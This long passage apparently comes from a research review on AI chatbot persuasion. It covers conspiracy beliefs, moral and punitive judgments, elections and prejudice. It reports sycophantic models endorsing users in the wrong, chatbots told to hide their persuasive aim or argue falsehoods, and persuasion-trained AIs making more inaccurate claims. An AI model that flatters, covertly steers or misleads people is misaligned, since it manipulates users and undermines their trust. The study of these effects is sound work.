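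Posting a claim puts a person's reputation at risk, so people may need to be fairly sure of it first. Most participants in the promoting group were probably not that sure. Debunking could also have changed posts more easily, by giving people facts to pass on or a reason to leave a rumour out. A conversation can affect what people believe and what they say differently, much as the British experiments found for attitudes and petition signatures. These posts were never published, though, so they are weaker evidence about behaviour than real signatures.

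### Does truth have an advantage?

The results so far support two interpretations. One is that truth has no built-in advantage in these conversations, and the outcome depends on the AI's instructions. The other is that truth has a partial advantage, which appears in large changes of belief, in what people post and when the AI must be accurate. Experiments on questions with known answers help to decide between these interpretations because it is clear which side is right.

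Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that the advantage of arguing for the correct answer depends on how confident people are initially. To keep an adviser's reputation from affecting the result, they looked at conversations in which the adviser's past record gave no clue to whether it was now right. The AI won people over 81% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 71% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. The estimated gap was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

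Nearly all of this gap came from people who were right at the start. The AI's success rate in talking them out of the correct answer fell from 82% when they were 50% confident to 60% when they were 90% confident. For people who were wrong at the start, its success rate in correcting them fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range. Knowledge seems to protect people from false arguments much more than misplaced confidence protects them from true ones.

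This fits the conspiracy experiments well. In these reasoning experiments, 0% confidence means completely unsure, which corresponds to a rating of 50 for a conspiracy theory, while ratings of 25 and 75 correspond to about 50% confidence. The undecided participants were therefore in the range where truth had almost no advantage on questions about physics and logic either. By the same reasoning, dialogues promoting a conspiracy theory should work less well on people who confidently and correctly reject it. The GPT-4o experiments excluded such people, so they could not test this.

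In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards either the right or the wrong answer. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, accuracy rose by 12 points when Claude argued for the right answer and fell by 15 when it argued for the wrong one. People chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong, but that gap overstates the advantage of truth, because people who took the quiz alone already got 70% right.

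A simple model shows how those numbers could arise. Suppose people knew 40% of the answers and guessed the other 60%, getting half of the guesses right, which gives the observed 70%. If Claude influenced only the guesses, it corrected 12 of every 30 wrong guesses and changed 15 of every 30 right guesses to wrong answers. True and false arguments would then have worked about equally well on people who didn't know the answer, and neither would have swayed people who did. Real quiz takers surely didn't divide so neatly into knowing and guessing, but the model matches the pattern in the reasoning experiments. A follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, which included questions about conspiracy theories, gave a similar result. Accuracy rose by 8 points with truthful persuasion and fell by 17.5 with deceptive persuasion.

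On average, undecided people have little defence against an AI that is free to lie, at least when their beliefs are measured immediately after one conversation. Truth gains an advantage when people already know something about the subject or when the AI has to stick to accurate claims.

The advantage of arguing for the truth may also come partly from the models. Language models usually give the correct answer by default, so a model assigned to argue for the truth is arguing for nearly what it would say anyway. Jones and colleagues found that the AI gave up its assigned position in 8% of conversations in which it was arguing for a falsehood, but in only one of 1,467 in which it was arguing for the truth. GPT-5, the newest model they tested, never explicitly gave up its position in 702 conversations. If the advantage depends on models resisting defending falsehoods or defending them badly,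 it could disappear as models get better at following instructions, unless developers train them to refuse.

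## Moral judgments, blame and punitive attitudes

Several experiments have found that chatbots shift people's moral judgments considerably, even though evidence can't settle moral questions the way it can settle factual claims. For example, it can't establish how wrong it is for a teacher to hit a sleepy pupil's hand with a ruler, or what punishment the teacher deserves. The evidence that chatbots make people more punitive is much weaker and comes from one study with 53 participants.

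### Wrongness and punishment

Researchers measure punitive attitudes mainly by describing a wrongdoer and asking how severe the punishment should be, or by asking about policies such as longer sentences or the death penalty. A person's answers to the two kinds of question can differ. Someone who supports harsh sentencing may be picturing a violent repeat offender, and may choose a mild sentence for the burglar in a case description.

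People also support the same punishment for different reasons. In the Japanese study *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty*, researchers asked 8,000 people whether the death penalty should remain as retribution, as a deterrent or for some other reason, or be abolished. Support based on deterrence depends partly on the belief that executions prevent crime, and evidence could change that belief. Support based on retribution is harder to change with evidence because it doesn't depend on what executions achieve.

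Wanting more punishment is also different from judging an act to be worse, because deciding on a punishment raises further questions, such as how much the person is to blame, what the punishment would achieve and who has the right to impose it. So a study that measures only how immoral people find an act can't show whether they have become more punitive.

### An experiment with strict and lenient arguments

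Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, measured both. They recruited 53 young adults in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, and showed them eight short scenarios. These included a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, a judge taking a criminal case although the defendant is a friend, and a man loudly telling his wife that the dinner she cooked is awful. The researchers chose scenarios that people in a pilot study had found moderately immoral, so that ratings could move in either direction.

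Participants rated how immoral each act was and how much punishment the person deserved, both from 1 to 9. They then spent five minutes with a chatbot built on Doubao, a language model from the Chinese company ByteDance. They spoke aloud and the chatbot replied in text. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's immorality rating, while for the other four it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Participants then rated the scenario again, and 47 did so a third time 14 to 16 days later.

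If a participant's first immorality rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for instance by mentioning the pressures the wrongdoer was under. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness, for instance by asking about harm the participant had overlooked. At exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. Its instructions were never to reveal its aim.

The chatbot argued for strictness with only 26 of the 47 people who returned, because the others never rated a relevant scenario low enough. The table shows these 26 people's average ratings.

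| Rating and conversation | Before | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immorality, strict arguments | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Immorality, lenient arguments | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Immorality, neutral topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Punishment, strict arguments | 3.23 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| Punishment, lenient arguments | 6.52 | 6.35 | 6.23 |
| Punishment, neutral topic | 4.46 | 4.49 | 4.40 |

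Immorality ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, and both changes were still statistically significant two weeks later. All 47 people heard arguments for leniency in some scenarios, and their average immorality rating for those scenarios fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

The punishment results are less consistent. Teng and colleagues first combined both directions of persuasion by measuring how far each rating moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, as a share of the starting rating. Immediately after the conversation, punishment ratings had moved by 12.7%, compared with 2.8% after neutral conversations (d = 0.305, p = 0.026). Two weeks later the figures were 6.9% and 3.6%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). When the researchers analyzed the two directions separately, the only significant change was the rise from 3.23 to 4.25 two weeks after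 strict arguments (p = 0.039).

Teng and colleagues write in the abstract that the effects "did not extend to punishment", and in the text they call the influence on punishment limited and inconsistent. This is a fair summary, and anyone who cites the study as proof that chatbots make people more punitive claims more than the researchers do.

### Effect sizes that look like a mistake

The abstract also states that the effect on moral judgments grew stronger over the two weeks. The ratings do not support this, because none of the changes between the second and third ratings was significant. The claim relies on the published values of Cohen's d, which rise from 1.58 to 2.27 for strict arguments.

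Those values appear to be standard deviations entered in place of d. For strict arguments, immorality ratings had risen by 1.48 points at two weeks. If the published 2.27 is the standard deviation of people's changes, then d is 1.48 ÷ 2.27 = 0.65. A standard test on 26 people then gives p = 0.008 after correction for three comparisons, which exactly matches the published p-value. The same calculation closely reproduces the other p-values for the strict and lenient conversations.

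On this reading, d for strict arguments was 0.79 immediately and 0.65 two weeks later. For lenient arguments in the full sample, it was 0.61 and then 0.64. These effects are still substantial and they lasted, but they did not clearly grow. The variation between people grew instead. The published d of 1.95 for the delayed rise in punishment ratings becomes 0.52.

### How reliable is the rise in punishment ratings?

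The rise of 1.02 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.8, based on the corrected reading of the standard deviation. Because the sample was so small, the true change could be trivial or quite large.

The p-value of 0.039 is corrected for the three comparisons between time points within the strict conversations. But the researchers made the same three comparisons for the lenient and neutral conversations, and correcting for all nine would raise the p-value to about 0.12. An overall test does support the result, since it showed that punishment ratings changed differently across the three kinds of conversation (p = 0.001). Most of the rise, 0.71 points, had already happened immediately after the conversation but wasn't yet statistically significant, so the delay is less odd than it sounds.

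The midpoint rule is a more serious problem because of regression to the mean. The chatbot argued for strictness only about acts that a participant had just rated unusually low, and for leniency only about acts they had rated high. Ratings that drifted back towards the participant's usual view would look like successful persuasion in both directions. This drift wouldn't show up in the average for the neutral conversations, because that average includes both high and low ratings, whose opposite drifts would cancel out.

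The drift could account for more than a third of the observed rise. If a person's punishment ratings two weeks apart correlate at 0.7 (an assumed figure), scenarios that start at 3.23, when the average is 4.46, would rise by 0.3 × 1.23 = 0.37 points with no persuasion.

Teng and colleagues address this objection in their supplement. They split the neutral-conversation scenarios by whether participants had first rated them above or below 5, and compared each set with the matching persuasive conversations. Immorality ratings changed immediately after the persuasive conversations but not after the neutral ones, which is good evidence that the immediate effect on moral judgments was real.

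The check is less convincing about the later ratings. By the follow-up, the high ratings in the neutral condition had also fallen significantly, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. They argue that persuasion lasted, since ratings after the lenient conversations did not change. But if untreated ratings fall while treated ones stay the same, the gap between them shrinks. Comparing the change from the first rating to the last in persuaded and unpersuaded scenarios with similar starting points would settle the matter, but the supplement does not report this comparison. The check also covers only immorality, so it doesn't answer the objection for punishment.

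Another possible explanation is that discussing an act for five minutes moderates people's views of it, whichever side the chatbot takes. Since the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, the design can't separate the effect of its arguments from the effect of thinking the case through. A better experiment would randomize the direction the chatbot argues in every scenario and include a balanced discussion of the same act.

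Even taken at face value, the result is about people who began with mild views, not people who already judged harshly. After the strict arguments, their average punishment rating was 4.25, still below the midpoint. The chatbot was also instructed to argue only about immorality, not punishment, so the study doesn't show what a chatbot could do if told to argue for tougher sentences.

Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. But a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for one side and still like it, so asking participants whether they had noticed anything would have been a more direct test.

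### Other evidence on punishment

Teng and colleagues' experiment seems to be the only one in which people wanted more punishment after talking to an AI, although sentencing research in law and criminology could contain others. The claim that chatbots raise punitive attitudes is therefore based on one small study, and it does not appear in that study's abstract.

The closest evidence suggests that talking to AI makes people less punitive, if anything. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o: a deontological one that reasoned from moral rules, such as a rule against killing, and a utilitarian one that favoured whatever did the most good overall. In one experiment, 274 Americans either discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of these chatbots or judged the dilemmas alone. They then rated 11 new policies that their local government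 might introduce, including one that would let judges impose the death penalty for the most severe crimes.

The rule-based chatbot lowered people's intention to vote for the death penalty policy by an estimated 0.30 points on a seven-point scale (0.08 to 0.57), although neither chatbot's task was to discuss policy. Agreement with the policy did not change significantly.

This estimate is an *indirect effect*. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much the chatbot strengthened people's rule-based inclinations and how strongly those inclinations were associated with opposing the policy, then multiplied the two. Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of only the first estimate, because people who reason from rules may also differ in other ways, such as religion, that influence their views on executions. An indirect effect can appear even when the average vote has not changed, if the conversation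 also shifted votes in the opposite direction in some other way.

The result probably doesn't reflect greater leniency, either. By the same method, the rule-based chatbot lowered voting intentions for all 11 policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and a ban on most private gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules become wary of approving anything that might be wrong, so they prefer to leave things as they are. If so, the same conversations might make people less willing to abolish the death penalty where it already exists.

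AI can also influence views on punishment without a conversation. In the two experiments of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some with an AI whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. The attitudes of those who used the AI moved towards its position. One of the issues was the death penalty, and an example in Science News Explores' *Sneaky* shows the AI suggesting that it should be illegal, which again favours less punishment.

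Other large experiments include crime policy only as one topic among many. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* tested single messages on ten American policy issues with 25,982 people. The issues covered criminal justice, among other areas, but the main analysis estimates persuasion across all ten.

Nobody seems to have run a chatbot version of the deep canvassing experiment on prisons, in which an AI would argue for or against harsher sentences and researchers would ask participants about the same sentences weeks later. It would be easy to run, since the methods used to study conspiracy beliefs and British policy issues would need little adaptation.

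### How long shifts in moral reasoning last

Lyu and colleagues' other experiment offers better evidence than Teng and colleagues' that a change in moral judgment can last for weeks, because the chatbot's position did not depend on people's first answers. The 124 participants first judged the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with either the rule-based or the consequence-based chatbot, chosen at random, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again.

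To measure each kind of reasoning separately, the researchers used ten dilemmas in which a harmful act would do more good than harm and ten in which it would not. Someone who thinks only about consequences accepts the harm in the first set and rejects it in the second. Someone who follows a rule against harm rejects it in both. The scores come from two formulas, where *A* is the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the first set and *B* the share they reject in the second:

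consequence-based score = *B* − *A*

rule-based score = *A* ÷ (1 − consequence-based score)

A person who rejects 6 of 10 harmful acts in the first set and 9 of 10 in the second scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for consequences and 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.86 for rules. A single score from "strict" to "lenient" would not distinguish a person who had started caring more about consequences from one who had started caring less about rules.

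Each chatbot strengthened the kind of reasoning it used and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the discussion, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in rule-based reasoning and 0.98 in consequence-based reasoning. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Allowing for small differences at the start, about 57% of the gap in rule-based reasoning and 83% of the gap in consequence-based reasoning remained. Lyu and colleagues describe this as "only slight decay", which understates how much the gap in rule-based reasoning shrank.

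Participants averaged about 49 exchanges with the chatbot. Afterwards, they judged the same dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have remembered the chatbot's verdicts. The experiment does not show that people would reason differently about dilemmas they had not discussed.

### Advice with and without reasons

Advice on moral dilemmas may change people's judgments even when it gives no reasons, whereas debunking dialogues lost about three-quarters of their effect when evidence and reasoning were removed. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 Americans whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to their death to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Participants first read a short transcript that advised for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice included either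 several sentences of argument or none, and the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor".

| Source named | Reasons given | Said pushing is right, when advised to sacrifice one | Said pushing is right, when advised not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of at least 43 percentage points in every row, while adding reasons made no significant difference. Each test of the reasons involved only about 290 to 350 people, so it could have missed a real gap of ten points. But advice without reasons had slightly more influence in three of the four comparisons, so there is no sign that the reasons helped.

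Krügel and colleagues suggest that people take advice on a dilemma because it offers a way out of an unpleasant choice, and find reasons for their decision afterwards. Consistent with this, among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT saw the source as less of a moral authority but rated the advice as more plausible, although the words were identical. Perhaps people who follow a source they don't much respect need to believe that the advice was good.

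Unlike in a debunking dialogue, participants gave no judgment before they read the advice, so many may have had no firm view for the AI to change. There was no group without advice, so we can't tell how much of the 43 points came from each direction of advice. The analysis included only people who could later say what the advice was and who had given it. Excluding those who paid little attention probably makes the influence look larger. ChatGPT generated the answers in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and Krügel and colleagues note that later versions recognised this dilemma and didn't take a side.

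In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan to judge the bridge dilemma and a version in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley towards one person. Participants then read a ChatGPT argument against their judgment. About 37% reversed their judgment in the bridge dilemma and 32% in the switch dilemma. People who had been less confident or had found the decision harder were more likely to reverse, but general trust in AI did not predict reversal.

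The six-point scale had no middle option, so a reversal could be as small as a move from 3 to 4. The experiment also had no group that simply answered twice or read a counterargument written by a human. Some of the reversals might have happened anyway, especially among people who were unsure, and the study cannot show whether a counterargument is more persuasive when it comes from an AI.

### Flattery and blame

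People also bring chatbots their own quarrels, where the moral question is how much they are to blame. A chatbot can influence their answer simply by siding with them. *Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how common it is. The study used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, all from posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, 11 leading models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

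The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or a critical AI. On scales from 1 to 7, all participants then rated how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

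| Experiment | Feeling in the right, sycophantic minus critical | Willingness to repair, sycophantic minus critical |
|---|---|---|
| First, imagined conflict | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Second, imagined conflict | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Third, real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people know much more about their own conflicts than any reply can cover. As in the bridge experiment, the source made little difference. In the second experiment, people trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgment just as much.

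These numbers compare flattery with criticism, so they do not measure how much flattery alone changes people's views. Much of the gap could come from critical replies making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. Comparing each person's ratings before and after the chat would have helped separate the two effects.

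Someone who feels more in the right may blame the other person more, but Cheng and colleagues did not ask whether participants wanted that person to suffer any consequences. They also had participants write to the other person, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. This measure is closer to behaviour than a rating is, but it was exploratory.

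People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones and were about 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. Similarly, participants in the conspiracy research gave better ratings to the AI that argued for conspiracy theories.

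## Political opinions and prejudice weeks after the conversation

In the two largest experiments that followed political opinions over time, more than half of a chatbot's effect had faded after about a month, whereas the effect on conspiracy beliefs in the 2024 experiment had barely faded after two. Researchers have tested only some of the possible explanations for this difference.

### British opinions after a month

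*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in December 2025, reports three experiments with 19 language models and 707 British political issues. It counts 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, and there were 42,357 different individuals. Participants rated a policy on the usual 0–100 scale before and after discussing it with an AI that argued for an assigned position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

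The first experiment had two rounds of conversations, but some people in the first round read a static 200-word message written by GPT-4o instead of having a conversation. The table shows effects relative to a control group and includes only people who also answered a month later.

| What participants received | Immediate effect | One month later | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o conversation, first round | 8.8 points | 3.2 points | 36% |
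| GPT-4o conversation, second round | 9.0 points | 3.8 points | 42% |
| Static message, first round | 6.1 points | 3.0 points | 50% |

Conversation was clearly more persuasive than a static message at first. The third experiment found a similar advantage for GPT-4.5, whose conversations moved opinions 3.6 points further than its static messages. But a month after the first experiment, people who had read 200 words had moved about as far as people who had argued with the AI for nine minutes. The gap shrank by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.019), although conversation could still have been ahead by a point or so. Measuring opinions only once, straight after the conversation, can therefore greatly overstate the advantage of talking over reading.

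### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes an AI more persuasive. Larger models did somewhat better. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training added about 1.6 points. How a company trains its model after that can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

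The researchers then trained AIs to persuade. They used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to build a *reward model*, a second AI that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose one. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the effect of two openly available models, but only 0.6 points on average to the effect of commercial ones. The smaller open model has 8 billion parameters and can run on a good laptop. Its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which Hackenburg and colleagues note made it at least as persuasive as the ordinary GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most successful conversations made no detectable difference.

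An AI told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on deep canvassing, or on appeals to the person's moral values, moved opinions less than the instruction to be persuasive. Giving the AI personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

Prompts that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The correlation was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99 because there were only eight kinds of prompt. Nobody randomised the number of claims separately, and a prompt that asks for evidence probably also changes the AI's tone and structure. Still, the result fits the conspiracy experiments, in which conversations without evidence lost most of their effect.

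The AI's claims were less accurate when it gave dense information. Overall, an automated checker rated 81% of its claims as more true than false. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% under the information prompt and 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped similarly. The reward model made the open models more persuasive but slightly less accurate.

The false claims may not be what persuaded people. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. They also told one model to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A more likely explanation for the errors is that a model made to give many facts runs out of accurate ones.

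Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. The one-month results come from GPT-4o without the persuasion training, so they don't show whether these larger effects would last. The early advantage of conversation over text did not last.

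### Voters in three countries

Changing someone's vote might be harder than changing their view of a policy, since people often know a lot about the candidates and feel loyal to a party. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

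The table shows how many more people said they would vote for a candidate when the AI argued for that candidate than when it argued for the rival.

| Country | Candidate | Difference in vote choice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points (1.8 to 4.4) |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 points (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 points (5.1 to 11.8) |
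| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points (2.2 to 10.3) |

These figures combine the effects of two AIs supporting opposing candidates, so a single AI moved fewer people. In the United States, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris AI, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump AI. American voters may have moved less than voters in other countries because they already knew so much about Trump. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about, but Lin and colleagues' experiments were not designed to test this explanation.

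In the Canadian and Polish experiments, researchers told some of the AIs not to use facts and evidence. This clearly weakened the effect for Poilievre, whose share of the vote rose by 7.2 points after the standard conversations and by 2.5 after those without facts. It did not significantly weaken the effect for Carney or either Polish candidate, but moderate reductions could easily have gone unnoticed because someone can warm to a candidate a good deal without switching their vote. Lin and colleagues also examined the AIs' strategies and conclude that the AIs persuade mainly with relevant facts and evidence.

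Some of those facts were wrong, and in all three countries the AIs arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The models had instructions to be truthful, so the inaccuracies probably came from gaps or imbalances in what they had learned. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how far the results apply to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month after the American conversations. Since the original effect was small, what remained might amount to less than one voter in a hundred. That could still matter in a very close election if a campaign reached enough people, but few voters may choose to spend several minutes discussing a candidate with a chatbot.

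### Prejudice

Deep canvassers have reduced prejudice for months with one conversation, so two teams tried having an AI use the same methods. Their results conflict less than they first appear to.

In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had 1,108 Americans talk with an AI about either immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice (d = 0.12) and increased support for pro-immigration policies (d = 0.14). Both effects are small, but human canvassers achieved only d = 0.08 in the earlier immigration experiments. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election, prejudice was still 2.6 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100 (p = 0.005).

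The immediate effect is given in standard deviations and the later one in points, so the estimate of how much lasted depends on how widely people's answers varied. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the immediate effect would be 3 points and 85% of it would have lasted, compared with 71% if the standard deviation were 30. Both percentages are very rough, because the p-value implies an interval of about 0.8 to 4.4 points for the later effect.

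In the transcripts, prejudice fell most when the AI asked about the person's experience of immigration, the person said they had little, and the AI told a specific immigrant's story. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change. Transcripts of debunking dialogues showed the opposite, but the finding fits the human canvassing experiments, in which stories worked and arguments alone did not. However, Costello and colleagues did not randomise the stories, and people willing to admit inexperience may be easier to persuade anyway.

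In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (2026), Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues had GPT-4o discuss transgender rights with Americans in November 2024. The AI tried to connect the issue to values each participant had endorsed in a questionnaire, such as fairness or loyalty. The control group had no conversation. Of the 2,877 people assigned to the two groups, 2,681 answered immediately and 1,155 answered again a week later.

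The researchers conclude that the gains shrank greatly within the week. The table shows their most heavily adjusted estimates, which account for differences between the people who stayed in the study and those who dropped out.

| Outcome | Immediate effect | One week later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people, 0–100 | 3.9 points | 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.7) |
| Support for transgender rights, standardised | 0.09 | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
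| Willingness to act, standardised | 0.23 | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.17) |

Only the effect on willingness to act clearly faded, since even the top of its later interval is below the immediate effect. For warmth, the later interval includes both no effect and the full original gain. The estimate for support did not shrink, but with fewer than half the participants left, it was no longer statistically significant. "Faded within a week" is therefore a fair description of the effect on people's intentions to sign petitions or share messages, but it is uncertain whether the effect on their attitudes faded.

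The AI had instructions to end by suggesting action, which may have made participants briefly enthusiastic. Some participants may also have given the answers that the conversation was clearly meant to encourage. A control conversation would not have removed that second problem, but it would have made the groups more alike in other ways. About 12% of the treatment group dropped out before answering for the first time, compared with 1.5% of the control group, which had no conversation to complete.

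Matching the AI's message to people's values may have helped less than intended. The AI emphasized fairness most in about nine out of ten conversations, regardless of what the participant valued most. Closer matches were associated with larger immediate gains in warmth, but not with larger gains a week later.

### Ukraine, kidney sales and trade

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) used GPT-4o to bring people closer together on American support for Ukraine. The 811 participants rated their view from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). People who chose the midpoint could not take part. One chatbot argued for the midpoint, keeping support at its current level. The other discussed the issue while reassuring people about the opinion they already held.

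The persuasive chatbot moved people 0.39 steps closer to the midpoint than the reassuring one did (0.26 to 0.52). Walter describes this as a reduction in polarisation of about 20 percentage points. The figure is more likely a relative fall of about 20%, since 0.39 is a fifth of a distance of about two steps. Most people did not change their answer. The comparison would exaggerate the effect if the reassuring chatbot had pushed people away from the midpoint, but the gap between liberals and conservatives in the group that talked to it stayed the same.

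Walter's follow-up reached 70% of participants an average of 29 days later, and the effect was still statistically significant. It looked like a separate survey, with a different researcher's name, a new layout and unrelated questions. This design is unusually good because people who did not know they were in the same study had no obvious reason to please the researcher or repeat their earlier answer.

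A second experiment, on immigration, found no significant difference between the chatbot, a paid participant and a written list of the same arguments. It had no untreated group and again excluded people at the midpoint, so regression to the mean could explain some of the change in all three groups.

The longest follow-up is in Sheen's (2025) master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*. Sheen had GPT-3.5 argue for letting people buy and sell kidneys legally, a policy that most economists support and most of the public does not. The chatbot used one of four styles: appeals to the overall good, appeals to moral duty, emotional appeals or stories. The control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. All four styles raised support immediately, and most of the changes were still detectable after a week. At seven weeks, only stories still had a significant effect.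 At eighteen weeks, Sheen still found an effect after combining the results for all four styles.

The result for stories is uncertain because only 449 people remained at seven weeks, about 90 in each of five groups, so an effect could reach significance in one group and not another by chance. Sheen also found no overall difference in persuasiveness between the styles. The combined result at eighteen weeks is more useful because it shows that a change in a policy attitude can last four months, at least on a subject most people rarely discuss. A second study, on free trade, followed people for only a week.

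### How the studies compare

| Study | Interval | Immediate effect | Left at follow-up | Participants lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 conspiracy experiment | Two months | 16.8 points | Close to 100% | 32% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British policies | One month | 8.8 and 9.0 points | 36% and 42% | About a third |
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | More than a month | 2.2 and 3.1 points in vote choice | About a third | Not in the abstract |
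| Costello and colleagues, immigrants | Five weeks | d = 0.12 | 2.6 points, probably most of the effect | Not in the abstract |
| Crabtree and colleagues, warmth towards transgender people | One week | 3.9 points | 43%, very uncertain | 57% |
| Walter, Ukraine | 29 days | 0.39 steps out of 7 | Still significant | 30% |
| Sheen, kidney sales | Eighteen weeks | Rise with all four styles | Overall rise still detectable | 45% |

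The British study lost about a third of its participants, an estimate based on its sample sizes. Around 29,000 people entered the second round of conversations, and the analysis of persistence covers about 19,000. For the American voters, the third that remained is a third of the study's overall effect, not specifically of the effect on vote choice.

David Rand is an author of the first four studies in the table, which include both the highest and the lowest rates of persistence, so a single team's habits are unlikely to explain why the rates differ.

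### Who comes back

The follow-up would exaggerate persistence if people whose opinions had changed were more willing to return, and researchers have tested this explanation more thoroughly than the others. In the British study, the immediate effect in the first round was 8.8 points among those who later returned and 8.4 among all participants, so the returners were only slightly easier to persuade.

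Dropout made more difference in the transgender-rights study. A week later, the unadjusted difference in warmth between the groups was 3.8 points, but it fell to 1.6 once Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for how warm people had felt at the start. The people who came back from the treatment group had evidently started out warmer. Under worst-case assumptions about everyone who left, the conversations could have made people 5.8 points colder.

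Dropout can't explain the largest gap in the table, however, because the 2024 conspiracy experiment and the British study lost similar shares of their participants.

### How the question is worded

The personal wording of the statement people rated is probably not the main reason the change in conspiracy belief lasted. The statement described their own theory and was based on reasons they had typed, so they might remember it, and their last answer to it, better than a standard survey question about taxes. But people rated other theories on a fixed questionnaire, and most of the spillover to those theories also lasted two months. This is only a partial test of the explanation.

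The type of outcome may matter more. In the transgender-rights study, the same people had the same conversations, but their willingness to act faded while their support for rights apparently did not. No study in the table was designed to compare outcomes this way, and the intervals are so wide that the pattern could be partly due to chance.

### Whether people had to think

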